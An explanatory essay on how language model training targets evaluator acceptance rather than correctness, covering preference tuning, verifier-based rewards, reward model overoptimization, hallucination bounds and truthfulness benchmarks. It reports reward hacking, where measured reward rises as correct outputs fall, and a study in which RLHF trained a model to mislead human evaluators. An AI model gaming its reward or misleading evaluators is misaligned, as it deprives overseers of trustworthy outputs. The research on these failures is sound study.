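# Acceptability versus correctness as the target of language model training

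## Acceptance, correctness and the three stages of training

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is in a given text, and writes by choosing tokens one at a time from those probabilities. Developers train the model by running it on many examples and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve a score. Nobody has a score for truth that works on every question, so developers use what they can measure: resemblance to human writing, a judge's approval, or a pass from an automatic check. An output can do well on any of these and still be wrong, and training can then make similar errors more common.

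Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), also called the RLHF Book, gives two models the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had been through only the first stage of training, gave George W. Bush's name, then mentioned the governor of Florida, John McCain and a series of calendar entries. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same Llama model further, gave only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

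Both models named the right man, but their training scored different things. Pretraining scores the probability the model gave to the words a person actually wrote next. Preference tuning scores which of two answers a judge prefers. A judge would prefer the tidy answer to the rambling one, and a judge with a poor memory might also prefer a tidy answer that wrongly named Dick Cheney. A verifier, the automatic check used in the last stage, would extract the name, compare it with an answer key and return 1 or 0.

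### What each stage does

In pretraining, developers train the model on a vast body of text to minimise −log p(next word | words so far) at every position. The result is the base model. Nobody grades its outputs at this stage, so pretraining has an evaluator only in the loose sense that a continuation scores well to the degree that people wrote such things in similar contexts. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, distinguish this aim from two others with the example of a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time, but writers report heads 80% of the time because they like the word. A good model of the text gives heads a probability of 80%, while a good model of the coin gives it 60%. A model meant to guess the next toss should always say heads, because that guess is right most often. The probabilities in the text match those in the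 world only if the text consists of faithful reports, which it mostly doesn't. Wagner and Abend cite the finding that language models lean towards calling bananas green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same likelihood objective as pretraining, but on different text. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate those answers. Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model may continue with more quiz questions, while a fine-tuned one answers "Paris". Because the objective is still likelihood, SFT trains the model to reproduce any mistakes in the example answers along with everything else in them.

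Preference tuning starts with a judge choosing between two answers to the same prompt. Developers fit a reward model to many such choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that a judge prefers answer i to answer j is σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and 88% when answer i scores 2 points higher. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score would change nothing, and no score marks the boundary between wrong and correct answers. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative. Developers then train the language model with reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

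Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model. DPO replaces r in the formula above with the logarithm of the factor by which an answer's probability has grown, so it also learns any mistakes the judges made.

Verifier-based training, or RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), replaces the reward model with a check. If the model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, it writes out its working, and a program extracts the final number and compares it with 77. For code, the program runs tests. In the most common version, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and the update reinforces those that score above the group's average. If two of eight pass, the average is 0.25, and the update strongly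 reinforces the two passing answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, that this procedure amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers.

Real training recipes are more complicated than this sequence. DeepSeek R1, the 2025 model that popularized RLVR, went back to supervised fine-tuning after a long run of reinforcement learning and then mixed verifiers with reward models. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialists and merging their skills into one final model. To find which stage caused a fault in a finished model, someone therefore has to test the versions saved between stages.

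### Acceptance, correctness, usefulness

The evaluator is the person, reward model, language model acting as judge, or program that decides the reward. It accepts an output by preferring it, scoring it highly or passing it. An output is correct if it is true or does what the task requires, regardless of whether the evaluator accepts it. An accepted error is an incorrect output that the evaluator accepts, and the accepted-error share is the fraction of accepted outputs that are incorrect.

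Usefulness is distinct from both acceptance and correctness. An output is useful if the results of using it help the person who relies on it. A correct statement that a rash has eleven possible causes does little to help someone decide whether to go to hospital tonight.

These distinctions give three rewards. The true reward is the one an all-knowing grader would give. The judge's reward is what a real evaluator approves of. The proxy reward is the number that training uses, such as a reward model's estimate of the judge's approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports an experiment in which the first two diverged. The experiment trained a model directly on the true reward, which was possible because the questions had known answers, and then had people evaluate the results. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly and in some cases fell. On question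 answering, the model had learned to give the right answer without learning to explain it, and evaluators tended to mark themselves unsure.

Reward models also predict the judge's preferences imperfectly. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) reports that in practice they agree with new human comparisons 60–75% of the time at best, though part of that shortfall is presumably due to people disagreeing with each other. With a verifier, the judge's reward and the proxy are usually the same, because the result of the check is the training reward, so the remaining gap is between passing the check and being correct.

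Suppose a model produces 100 outputs before a training run and 100 after it.

| Per 100 outputs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 80 | 90 |
| Accepted and correct | 60 | 55 |
| Accepted errors | 20 | 35 |
| Accepted-error share | 20/80 = 25% | 35/90 ≈ 39% |

The reward rises from 80 to 90 because accepted errors increase by fifteen while accepted correct answers fall by five. A developer watching the reward would usually consider this a good run. It is an example of reward hacking, in which the measured reward goes up while the intended result gets worse. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives the conditions under which training changes a model in this way.

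The table shows a fall in correctness only if the evaluator rejects few correct answers. If all ten rejected outputs in the second column were right, and all twenty in the first were wrong, overall correctness would have risen from 60 to 65. Moya and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that their verifier accepts every correct answer, but real verifiers don't. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) models a typical case, in which a correct answer earns zero because the model wrapped it in LaTeX markup that the checker could not parse. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four widely used checkers on correct mathematical answers rewritten in equivalent forms. For one common configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the wrongful rejections among formats it was supposed to handle.

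According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers for mathematics have a precision of at least 0.99, meaning that at most 1% of the answers they accept are wrong, but they recognize only 86–93% of correct answers on average. Rejecting a correct answer wastes it, and if the checker rejects every correct answer in a group, all the rewards are equal and the group yields no update. Accepting a wrong answer encourages the model to repeat it. Random mistakes in either direction mostly slow learning down. In one experiment in the survey, a model still improved from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% with clean rewards. Mistakes are more dangerous when some feature of the answer reliably triggers them, because the model can learn to produce that feature.

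### Why a proxy comes apart from its aim

In a classic study from OpenAI, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far one can optimize against a reward model before the results get worse. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and called its score gold. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each proxy in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by sampling n answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest (best-of-n).

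The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score followed d(α − βd), where α and β are constants fitted to the data and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the answers have moved from those of the starting model. This gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimized further before the gold score fell. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of any size did barely better than chance.

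Noise is part of the explanation. If the proxy score is true quality plus an independent error of equal variance, an answer that scores two points above average has, in expectation, one extra point of quality and one point of error. Stronger selection increases both. As Gao and colleagues point out, this kind of noise makes the proxy overestimate quality but cannot make the gold score fall, so the downturn must have another cause. They attribute most of it to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may reward length itself, and optimization will then lengthen answers well past the point where length helps.

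This failure comes from what the proxy reward measures. It differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones from the same task. Here, as Lambert explains, the model gets better at earning the proxy reward on new prompts too.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that over-optimization also occurs in DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning version of the 2022 formula fit well when GPT-4's preferences stood in for the gold model's. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much improvement a given number of preference comparisons can support, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The best attainable gain grew in line with √(log M),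 where M is the number of comparisons. Over the range they tested, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) increases by only about 40%. More preference data therefore lets a developer optimize slightly further before quality declines.

All of these experiments share a limitation, which Gao and colleagues stated at the time. Their gold score was a model's output, so they measured the gap between a proxy and that model. If the model gave high scores to confident but wrong answers, those scores would still have counted as gold.

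### When acceptance tracks correctness

Acceptance is still useful because checking an answer is often much easier than producing one. Finding the prime factors of a large number can take years of computing, but confirming them takes one multiplication. Lambert explains the success of preference data the same way, saying that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, for both people and models.

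Good automated checks can be very accurate. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes an audit of program verifiers for scientific computing tasks. The researchers corrupted copies of valid outputs with wrong units, out-of-range values and contradictory fields. For structured outputs, the verifier accepted all 376 valid cases and rejected 750 of the 752 corrupted ones. The two it wrongly accepted were circuit values off by a single unit, which was within the tolerance the researchers had set. On a further 200 outputs labelled by people, the verifier's results matched the human labels for 98% of the valid outputs and 98% of the invalid ones.

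How reassuring such figures are depends on how often the model is right to begin with. With a verifier that is 98% accurate on both correct and incorrect answers, 2% of the accepted answers are wrong if half the model's answers are correct, but about 16% are wrong if the task is hard and only one answer in ten is correct. The verifier's accuracy may also change during training. Gupta and Joshi warn that nearly all published error rates come from fixed collections of outputs, whereas training keeps changing what the model writes. In one study they cite, a verifier working without an answer key caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model and 17% of those from a strong one.

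## Rare facts: errors a base model makes even on error-free text

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

DeepSeek-V3 had been through every stage of training, but Kalai and colleagues trace errors like this one to the first stage. They prove that a base model would invent birthdays even if every sentence in its training text were true, so copying false statements from the web can't be the only cause.

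Some models make no errors, so the proof has to show that modelling text well leads to errors. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything is never wrong, and neither is one that only recites sentences from an error-free corpus, but both model text badly. The first gives almost no probability to anything people write. The second gives zero probability to every true sentence it hasn't seen, so its pretraining loss becomes infinite as soon as one of those sentences appears.

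### Writing valid text and recognizing it

The proof compares generating text with a classification problem called Is-It-Valid. Every plausible statement on a topic belongs either to a set V of valid statements or to a set E of errors. Half the test items are valid statements, sampled in proportion to their frequency in the corpus, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. The classifier has to decide whether each item is valid or an error.

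Any language model can do this job. It labels a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues then show that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model writes an error.
- err_iiv is the fraction of Is-It-Valid items that the model gets wrong when it acts as a classifier.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small when each right answer has many plausible wrong ones.
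- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the 1/|E| threshold and the share of real text that does.

The factor of two comes from counting the classifier's two kinds of mistake. The first is labeling an error valid. Each such error appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model must give it a probability above 1/|E|, so the model produces it more than twice as often as it appears in the test. The second is labeling a valid statement an error because its probability falls below the threshold of 1/|E|. Valid statements make up half the test, so doubling the rate of these mistakes gives the share of real text below the threshold. A calibrated model puts the same share of its own output there. Valid statements below the threshold can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, since there are at most |V| of them,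 each with probability at most 1/|E|. The rest of the output below the threshold must be errors.

If a person's birthday never appears in the corpus, the best a model can do is give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the true one, which makes err_iiv one half. If "I don't know" counts as a second valid answer, the bound is 1 − 2/364, or about 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, about 99.7%.

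The argument works only if δ is small, and minimizing the pretraining loss tends to make it small. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probability of every statement above the threshold by some factor, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one. They show that δ equals the slope of the loss with respect to that factor, at a factor of one. If δ isn't zero, some adjustment of this kind would lower the loss, so the loss is not yet at a minimum. This is consistent with OpenAI's published measurements for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

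Calibration in this sense is a weak requirement. A model that gives every string the same probability also has δ = 0.

### Facts that appear once

Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to recognize misspellings it has never seen, but it cannot infer a person's birthday from their name. For such facts, the misclassification rate depends on how much the corpus leaves out, which Alan Turing's "missing mass" estimator approximates. It estimates the probability that the next draw will be something new as the fraction of the sample made up of items that occurred exactly once.

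Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the paper published in *Nature*, use this estimator to prove that, with at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training statements. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the corpus, divided by N. The term min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The third term allows for chance in a finite sample.

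Readers can easily misread sr as a fraction of people. Suppose the world has 1,000 people, 100 famous and 900 obscure. Half of all birthday statements are about the famous people and half are about the obscure ones, so each obscure person is the subject of one statement in 1,800. A corpus is a random sample of these statements.

| Expected values | 1,800 statements | 3,600 statements |
|---|---|---|
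| Obscure people the corpus never mentions | 331 | 122 |
| Obscure people it mentions once | 331 | 244 |
| Singleton rate | 331/1,800 ≈ 18.4% | 244/3,600 ≈ 6.8% |
| Chance that a new statement concerns someone unseen | 331/1,800 ≈ 18.4% | 122/1,800 ≈ 6.8% |

The last two rows agree, as Turing's result implies. In the smaller corpus, about half of the people with a recorded birthday appear only once, but the predicted error rate is 18% because famous people account for so many of the statements.

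A calibrated model trained on the smaller corpus will therefore get about 18% of its birthday statements wrong, even if it memorizes every date in the corpus. Its errors are about the 331 people who never appear there. The number of people who appear once, also 331, only provides an estimate of how many others are missing. The reciting model from earlier can avoid these errors because it is miscalibrated. All of its statements appear in the corpus, compared with 82% of those in new real text, so δ is 18% and the bound drops to about zero.

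With only 1,800 statements, the theorem gives no useful lower bound on the error rate. The allowance for chance is 1.9, which makes the bound −1.7, and an error rate can't be negative. The allowance falls to 0.12 at a million statements and 0.005 at a billion. Apart from this allowance, the bound is close to the best possible, since Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that memorizes what it sees, guesses uniformly on the rest, and has an error rate of roughly sr.

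Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove these errors. If writers decline to give a birthday one time in ten, a model that fits the text will also decline one time in ten, whether or not it has seen the date.

### Where the bound applies

Every country capital appears many times in the training data, so the singleton rate for capitals is about zero. The bound therefore allows an error rate near zero, and models seldom get capitals wrong. Books and articles are usually mentioned on several web pages, so their singleton rate should also be low, yet invented references have been one of the best-known failures of language models. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. They also attribute miscounted letters to poor models. When they asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3". One obstacle is that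 the model receives the word as chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE". The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly.

The bound is also uninformative for yes-or-no questions, because each right answer has only one wrong alternative and the second term exceeds any possible error rate. It also doesn't make errors inevitable in a finished system. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise output "I don't know", would never invent anything. Later training can move a model in that direction while making it less calibrated to the corpus, but they argue that common ways of grading models reward guessing instead.

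More data and retrieval both change which facts are rare, though neither helps with a birthday nobody has published. Doubling the corpus in the example cut the error rate from 18% to 7%, but doubling a real crawl also adds people who weren't in the smaller one, so the error rate should fall more slowly. Retrieval puts the document with the answer into the prompt, so the model only has to copy a date, which is a pattern it can learn.

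Kalai and Vempala's 2024 forerunner of the theorem assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under the same assumption, Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a model can't avoid errors by giving up calibration unless it also gives up saying anything new. If it assigns substantial probability to statements outside its training data, errors follow with high probability, regardless of how it came to do so. Their bound also doesn't weaken in the way they note for one version of the 2024 bound, which becomes vacuous once the corpus is large enough and so might suggest that more data could eliminate the errors.

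### Tests and objections

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this most directly in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on lists of film facts and varied how often the facts repeated. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false output rose from about 0% to about 50%. It rose only half as fast as the singleton rate because miscalibration, which the bound subtracts, also increased.

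They then deliberately increased miscalibration by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times late in fine-tuning. The model was T5-Small, an older and very small language model, and the examples were invented biographies with a singleton rate of about 28%. False output fell by roughly 40%, because the model became overconfident about some of the biographies it had seen and generated uncertain ones less often. Its accuracy when prompted for particular facts held steady, though without the repetition it would have kept improving slightly.

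I don't expect the 40% to carry over to current models. In GPT-2, whose architecture is much closer to theirs, the same late repetition made false output more common, and repetition at the start of training reduced it by only 8–10%.

Another objection is that many errors on rare facts don't come from missing knowledge. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the passage leading up to it, and as known if the model could usually answer all four questions about it, including two that asked about it in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall 25–33%. Encoding rates for popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points, while recall rates often differed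 by more than 25. When allowed to reason first, the models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

Part of the gap follows from the definitions, because encoding requires only one success out of two while knowledge requires four out of four. The result is also consistent with the bound, which sets a minimum. Wikipedia passages probably appear many times in a training corpus, so these errors are in addition to those the theorem predicts.

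*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) instead derives errors on random facts from limited memory. A model with a fixed memory budget achieves the lowest loss by giving high confidence to every fact and, unavoidably, to a fraction of the non-facts. Removing the last few false positives takes a great deal of memory unless the model also forgets or refuses more.

The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is more reasonable for birthdays than for science. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that under this assumption a model has almost no chance of discovering anything. They add a set of unseen candidates that the training data make plausible but don't confirm. If half of these are true, a model drawing on them makes one discovery per error; if a fifth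 are, it makes one per four errors. In experiments on chemical formulas and DNA sequences, they trained models on datasets with different singleton rates and counted exact matches with results from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Higher singleton rates consistently produced more discoveries. Repeating facts until a model no longer generates anything beyond them may therefore prevent some correct new answers as well as errors.

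### Changing the pretraining target

*PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) attributes errors on facts that the corpus does contain to how often each fact appears. If the corpus mentions a thousand times that brand A's shoes are red and once that brand B's are blue, a model can lower its loss by learning that shoes are red and ignoring the brand. The paper proposes lowering the probability of the common wrong answer while raising that of the right one.

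The method starts with a base model and a list of facts with known answers. For each type of question, such as who composed a film's music, it collects the model's most probable wrong answers and keeps the twenty most frequent. Each fact then yields five training pairs, each with the true answer as the chosen response and one of the twenty wrong answers, picked at random, as the rejected response. The loss is the DPO loss on these pairs plus a weighted next-token loss on the true statement. Both parts are necessary. DPO can reduce its loss by making the wrong answer less probable without making the right one more probable. With DPO alone, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure subjects, fell from 13.1% to 9.7%.

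| Accuracy | Base model | Next-token training on the same facts | PretrainRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, PopQA | 13.1% | 30.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 16.3% | 38.5% | 48.6% |
| Llama3-8B, PopQA | 23.7% | 13.4% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, Wikidata | 20.7% | 37.4% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, Wikidata | 24.0% | 31.5% | 47.6% |
| Llama3-8B, Wikidata | 27.6% | 53.2% | 64.7% |

For the two Qwen models on PopQA, about two-thirds of the gain came from training on the facts again, and the new loss added another eight to ten points. Llama3's fall under ordinary training is odd. Every method used the same settings, so the baseline may have been poorly tuned for that model.

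The larger limitation is that Liu and colleagues trained and tested the models on PopQA facts, and they describe no held-out facts. The table therefore measures how well the models memorized answers they had been given. Even so, Qwen3-14B, the largest model they tried, missed more than a third of the questions after training. They report no noticeable decline in other abilities, but the 4B model lost nearly six points on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and almost three on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It gained about three on MATH, a harder set of problems. They did not measure whether the models became less likely to invent answers about subjects outside PopQA.

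PretrainRL also adds a source of correct answers to check the model's answers against, which ordinary pretraining lacks. Without one, the model assigns probability to an invented date because it looks exactly like a true date, and this error arises before anyone has rewarded the model for pleasing them.

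## Contradictory text: when pretraining favours the true answer and when the familiar one

A model invents a birthday because the corpus doesn't contain the real one. On many other questions the corpus contains many answers, some true and some false, and the pretraining loss rewards a model for predicting both.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that are likely given the training text. GPT-3 answered 1241 × 123 with 14812, when the correct product is 152,643. That error is not an imitative falsehood, because hardly anyone would have written 14812 as the answer. A larger model should make fewer mistakes like this one but more imitative falsehoods, because it fits the training text better.

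To test this, Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people get wrong, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. One question was what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", a larger one wrote that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, and the largest wrote that you would have seven years of bad luck. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, and a person was truthful on 94%. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

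The scoring and the choice of questions both made large models look worse. "No comment" counts as truthful, which raises the score of a small model that seldom gives a definite answer. Lin and colleagues also kept 437 of the questions because the largest GPT-3 model did not consistently get them right. To check whether odd phrasing was the cause, they wrote questions with the same syntax but no misconception behind them, and larger models did better on those.

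The decline with size has since disappeared. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), Evans, Chua and Lin report that newer base models improve with scale, and that the strongest chat model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, probably performed close to human level. Base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from training after pretraining.

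TruthfulQA remains common in test suites, but a high score on the full set is now weak evidence that a model avoids misconceptions. The 2025 version pairs each question with one true and one false answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. It picked out the true answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. A small language model that other researchers had fine-tuned on the answers alone reached 83%. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Some of this is unavoidable, since "No" is often the right reply to a question about a myth. Namjoo and colleagues released a subset of 476 questions on which their classifier does barely better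 than chance.

### Equal numbers of right and wrong answers

TruthfulQA can't show how often each answer appeared in a model's training text. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) controlled this frequency by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x. The correct solution expands the bracket to 6x + 15 and ends at 2x + 15. In one corpus the wrong solutions contain random errors, so a wrong solution here might end at 2x + 11. In another they follow a false rule, a(b + c) = ab + c, which a model can learn because it is consistent. This rule turns the bracket into 6x + 5 and the answer into 2x + 5.

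Krestnikov then listed every wrong solution the error generator could have produced for a problem and computed

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each wrong solution))

Half of the solutions to each problem are correct, so if a model only reproduces frequencies, the correct solution's share is exactly 50%, however many forms the error can take. A higher share means that training favoured the correct solution more than its frequency alone would explain.

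| Parameters | Share of correct solution, random errors | Pairwise accuracy, random errors | Share of correct solution, consistent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 49.3% |

With random errors, the largest of these models gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability. A model of the same size gave it 59.4% when trained on a second corpus, in which each problem appeared with either a right or a wrong solution. With the consistent rule, models of every size showed no preference. The last column covers only problems whose right and wrong solutions are equally long, because shorter strings get more probability and the false rule tends to produce shorter solutions. Without that restriction, the correct solution's share was 43.5–48.8%.

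A small model can have a low share simply because it can't do the arithmetic, so the low shares at small sizes aren't evidence that small models favour errors. Krestnikov trained models of the same sizes on a related corpus with no errors. The largest gave the correct solution 99.7% of the probability, but the smallest gave it only 64.1% and spread the rest over wrong solutions absent from its training data.

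### Why pairwise tests exaggerate the preference

Most earlier work compared the correct answer with a single wrong one. Suppose a problem has twelve possible errors, about the average here, and the model hasn't memorized which one the corpus contained. If it assigns 50% probability to the correct solution and divides the rest evenly among the errors, each error gets about 4%. A pairwise test would give this model 100% accuracy because the correct solution is more probable than any single error, even though the model has no overall preference between right and wrong.

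The results for the real models were similar. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution scored 9 points above chance against all the errors and 37 points above chance in pairwise accuracy. At the three smaller sizes, the pairwise test showed a strong preference, but the full comparison showed none.

This problem also invalidated the paper's original explanation. Krestnikov had proposed that models favour truth because it takes less space to store, and had built two experiments to test this. Training a language model is closely related to compressing its text, and random errors compress badly because the model has to memorize each one separately. But a consistent false rule compresses about as well as a correct one.

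In one experiment, several false rules competed and each problem got one of them at random. Going from one rule to two raised pairwise accuracy from 47% to 79%, but the correct solution's share stayed at 48%. In the other, a single false rule added an offset from a stored table. As the table grew from one entry to 64, the correct solution's share at 86 million parameters rose from 56% to 72% against the one error in the corpus, but fell from 56% to 51% against all the errors the rule could have produced. Both apparent effects arose because the wrong answers' probability was split among more answers. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that preference for the correct answer grows with the complexity of the falsehood. He now treats compression as a motivation for the work, but the experiments do not measure it.

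A later experiment points to predictability instead. It scored every model against the same set of wrong answers and varied only how the corpus chose among them. When the choice was random, a model with 474 million parameters gave the correct solution a 54.9% share. When the error followed a learnable rule, based on the last digit of one number in the problem, the share fell to 43.4%. The same contrast appeared in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters. The correct solution still scored higher than the particular error in the corpus, 65% to 35%, so the fall may partly reflect lower confidence in the correct arithmetic.

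The offset rule is an exception. It has a single entry in its table and is as consistent as any other rule, yet the correct solution's share stayed above 50% at every size. The rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the later steps valid, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference. The advantage over random errors may also depend on architecture, since a GPT-2-style model with 413 million parameters averaged only 51%.

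These are small models trained mostly on synthetic mathematics, so the 59% isn't an estimate for a commercial model. The contrast still plausibly explains which errors survive pretraining. People who make a calculation mistake get many different wrong answers, while people who believe the mirror superstition all say seven years. Krestnikov found a similar result on Wikipedia paragraphs in which a fixed mapping replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". Models trained on an even mixture of original and altered paragraphs favoured the original in 46–49% of pairs. The pairwise test is fair here because each paragraph has only one altered form.

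### Surprising truths and swings between checkpoints

Krestnikov tested models at the end of training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo 3 across checkpoints saved during pretraining. OLMo 3 is an open model family with 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions.

The prompt in their test of truth starts with labelled claims that are obviously true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", which is labelled False. It ends with either one of 287 surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, or one of 277 common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles. The model's score depends on whether it gives more probability to "True" or "False".

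The labelled examples fit equally well with a rule of labelling statements by whether they are true and a rule of labelling them by whether they sound true. A model can therefore mislabel a statement about Mercury even if it has learned how long the planet's day is, because it has picked up the second rule from the prompt.

Wen and colleagues found that OLMo 3 moved back and forth between favouring the true answer and the familiar one during pretraining, with no steady progress towards truth. They plot these results as curves, and give exact figures for a similar swing in an arithmetic test. The answers to the example sums happen to run 1, 2, 3, and the model must then solve 68 − 60. The correct answer is 8, but continuing the pattern gives 4. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

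Swings this large look like noise, and Wen and colleagues ran several checks:

- On ten ordinary datasets, including sentiment classification and general knowledge, the same models' scores stayed stable across pretraining.
- The swings also appeared in the difference in probability between the right and wrong answers, so they don't come from small changes tipping the model over a cutoff.
- One further training step, even with a very high learning rate, barely changed the probabilities. The state of a checkpoint is therefore stable locally, and ordinary jitter from step to step can't account for the swings.
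- Apertus, another open model family, showed the same behaviour in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

Averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the swings in the pattern tests but didn't remove them. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow ways of computing an answer compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent data determines which prevails, but they haven't shown this directly. The model also doesn't swing the same way on every dataset at once. A checkpoint that did well on one dataset often did badly on another, and even between two sets of film reviews, the correlation in performance was only 0.43.

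Wen and colleagues show how their tests can be used to choose a checkpoint. They compared one from 4.5 trillion tokens, which did well across the tests, with one from 4.9 trillion, which did badly. After identical fine-tuning on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general fine-tuning, the earlier checkpoint was also more robust to attacks that supply the opening words of a harmful answer (53% against 21%). Wen and colleagues did not report whether it kept its advantage on surprising truths after fine-tuning.

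### Representing truth without stating it

A model that follows the "sounds true" rule may still carry information about what is true. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Several research groups have found that a flat boundary in this space separates true statements from false ones across many subjects. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, asked why next-word prediction would produce such a boundary.

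Their answer is that false statements tend to appear together. If a page asserts that the moon landing was a hoax, the claim that the Earth is flat becomes a likelier continuation, so tracking whether the page is reliable improves prediction. In a simplified corpus, each example contains two facts that are both correct with probability ρ and otherwise both random. Working out from the first fact which kind of example this is saves up to

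H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits when predicting the second. The saving is one bit when half the examples are correct and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

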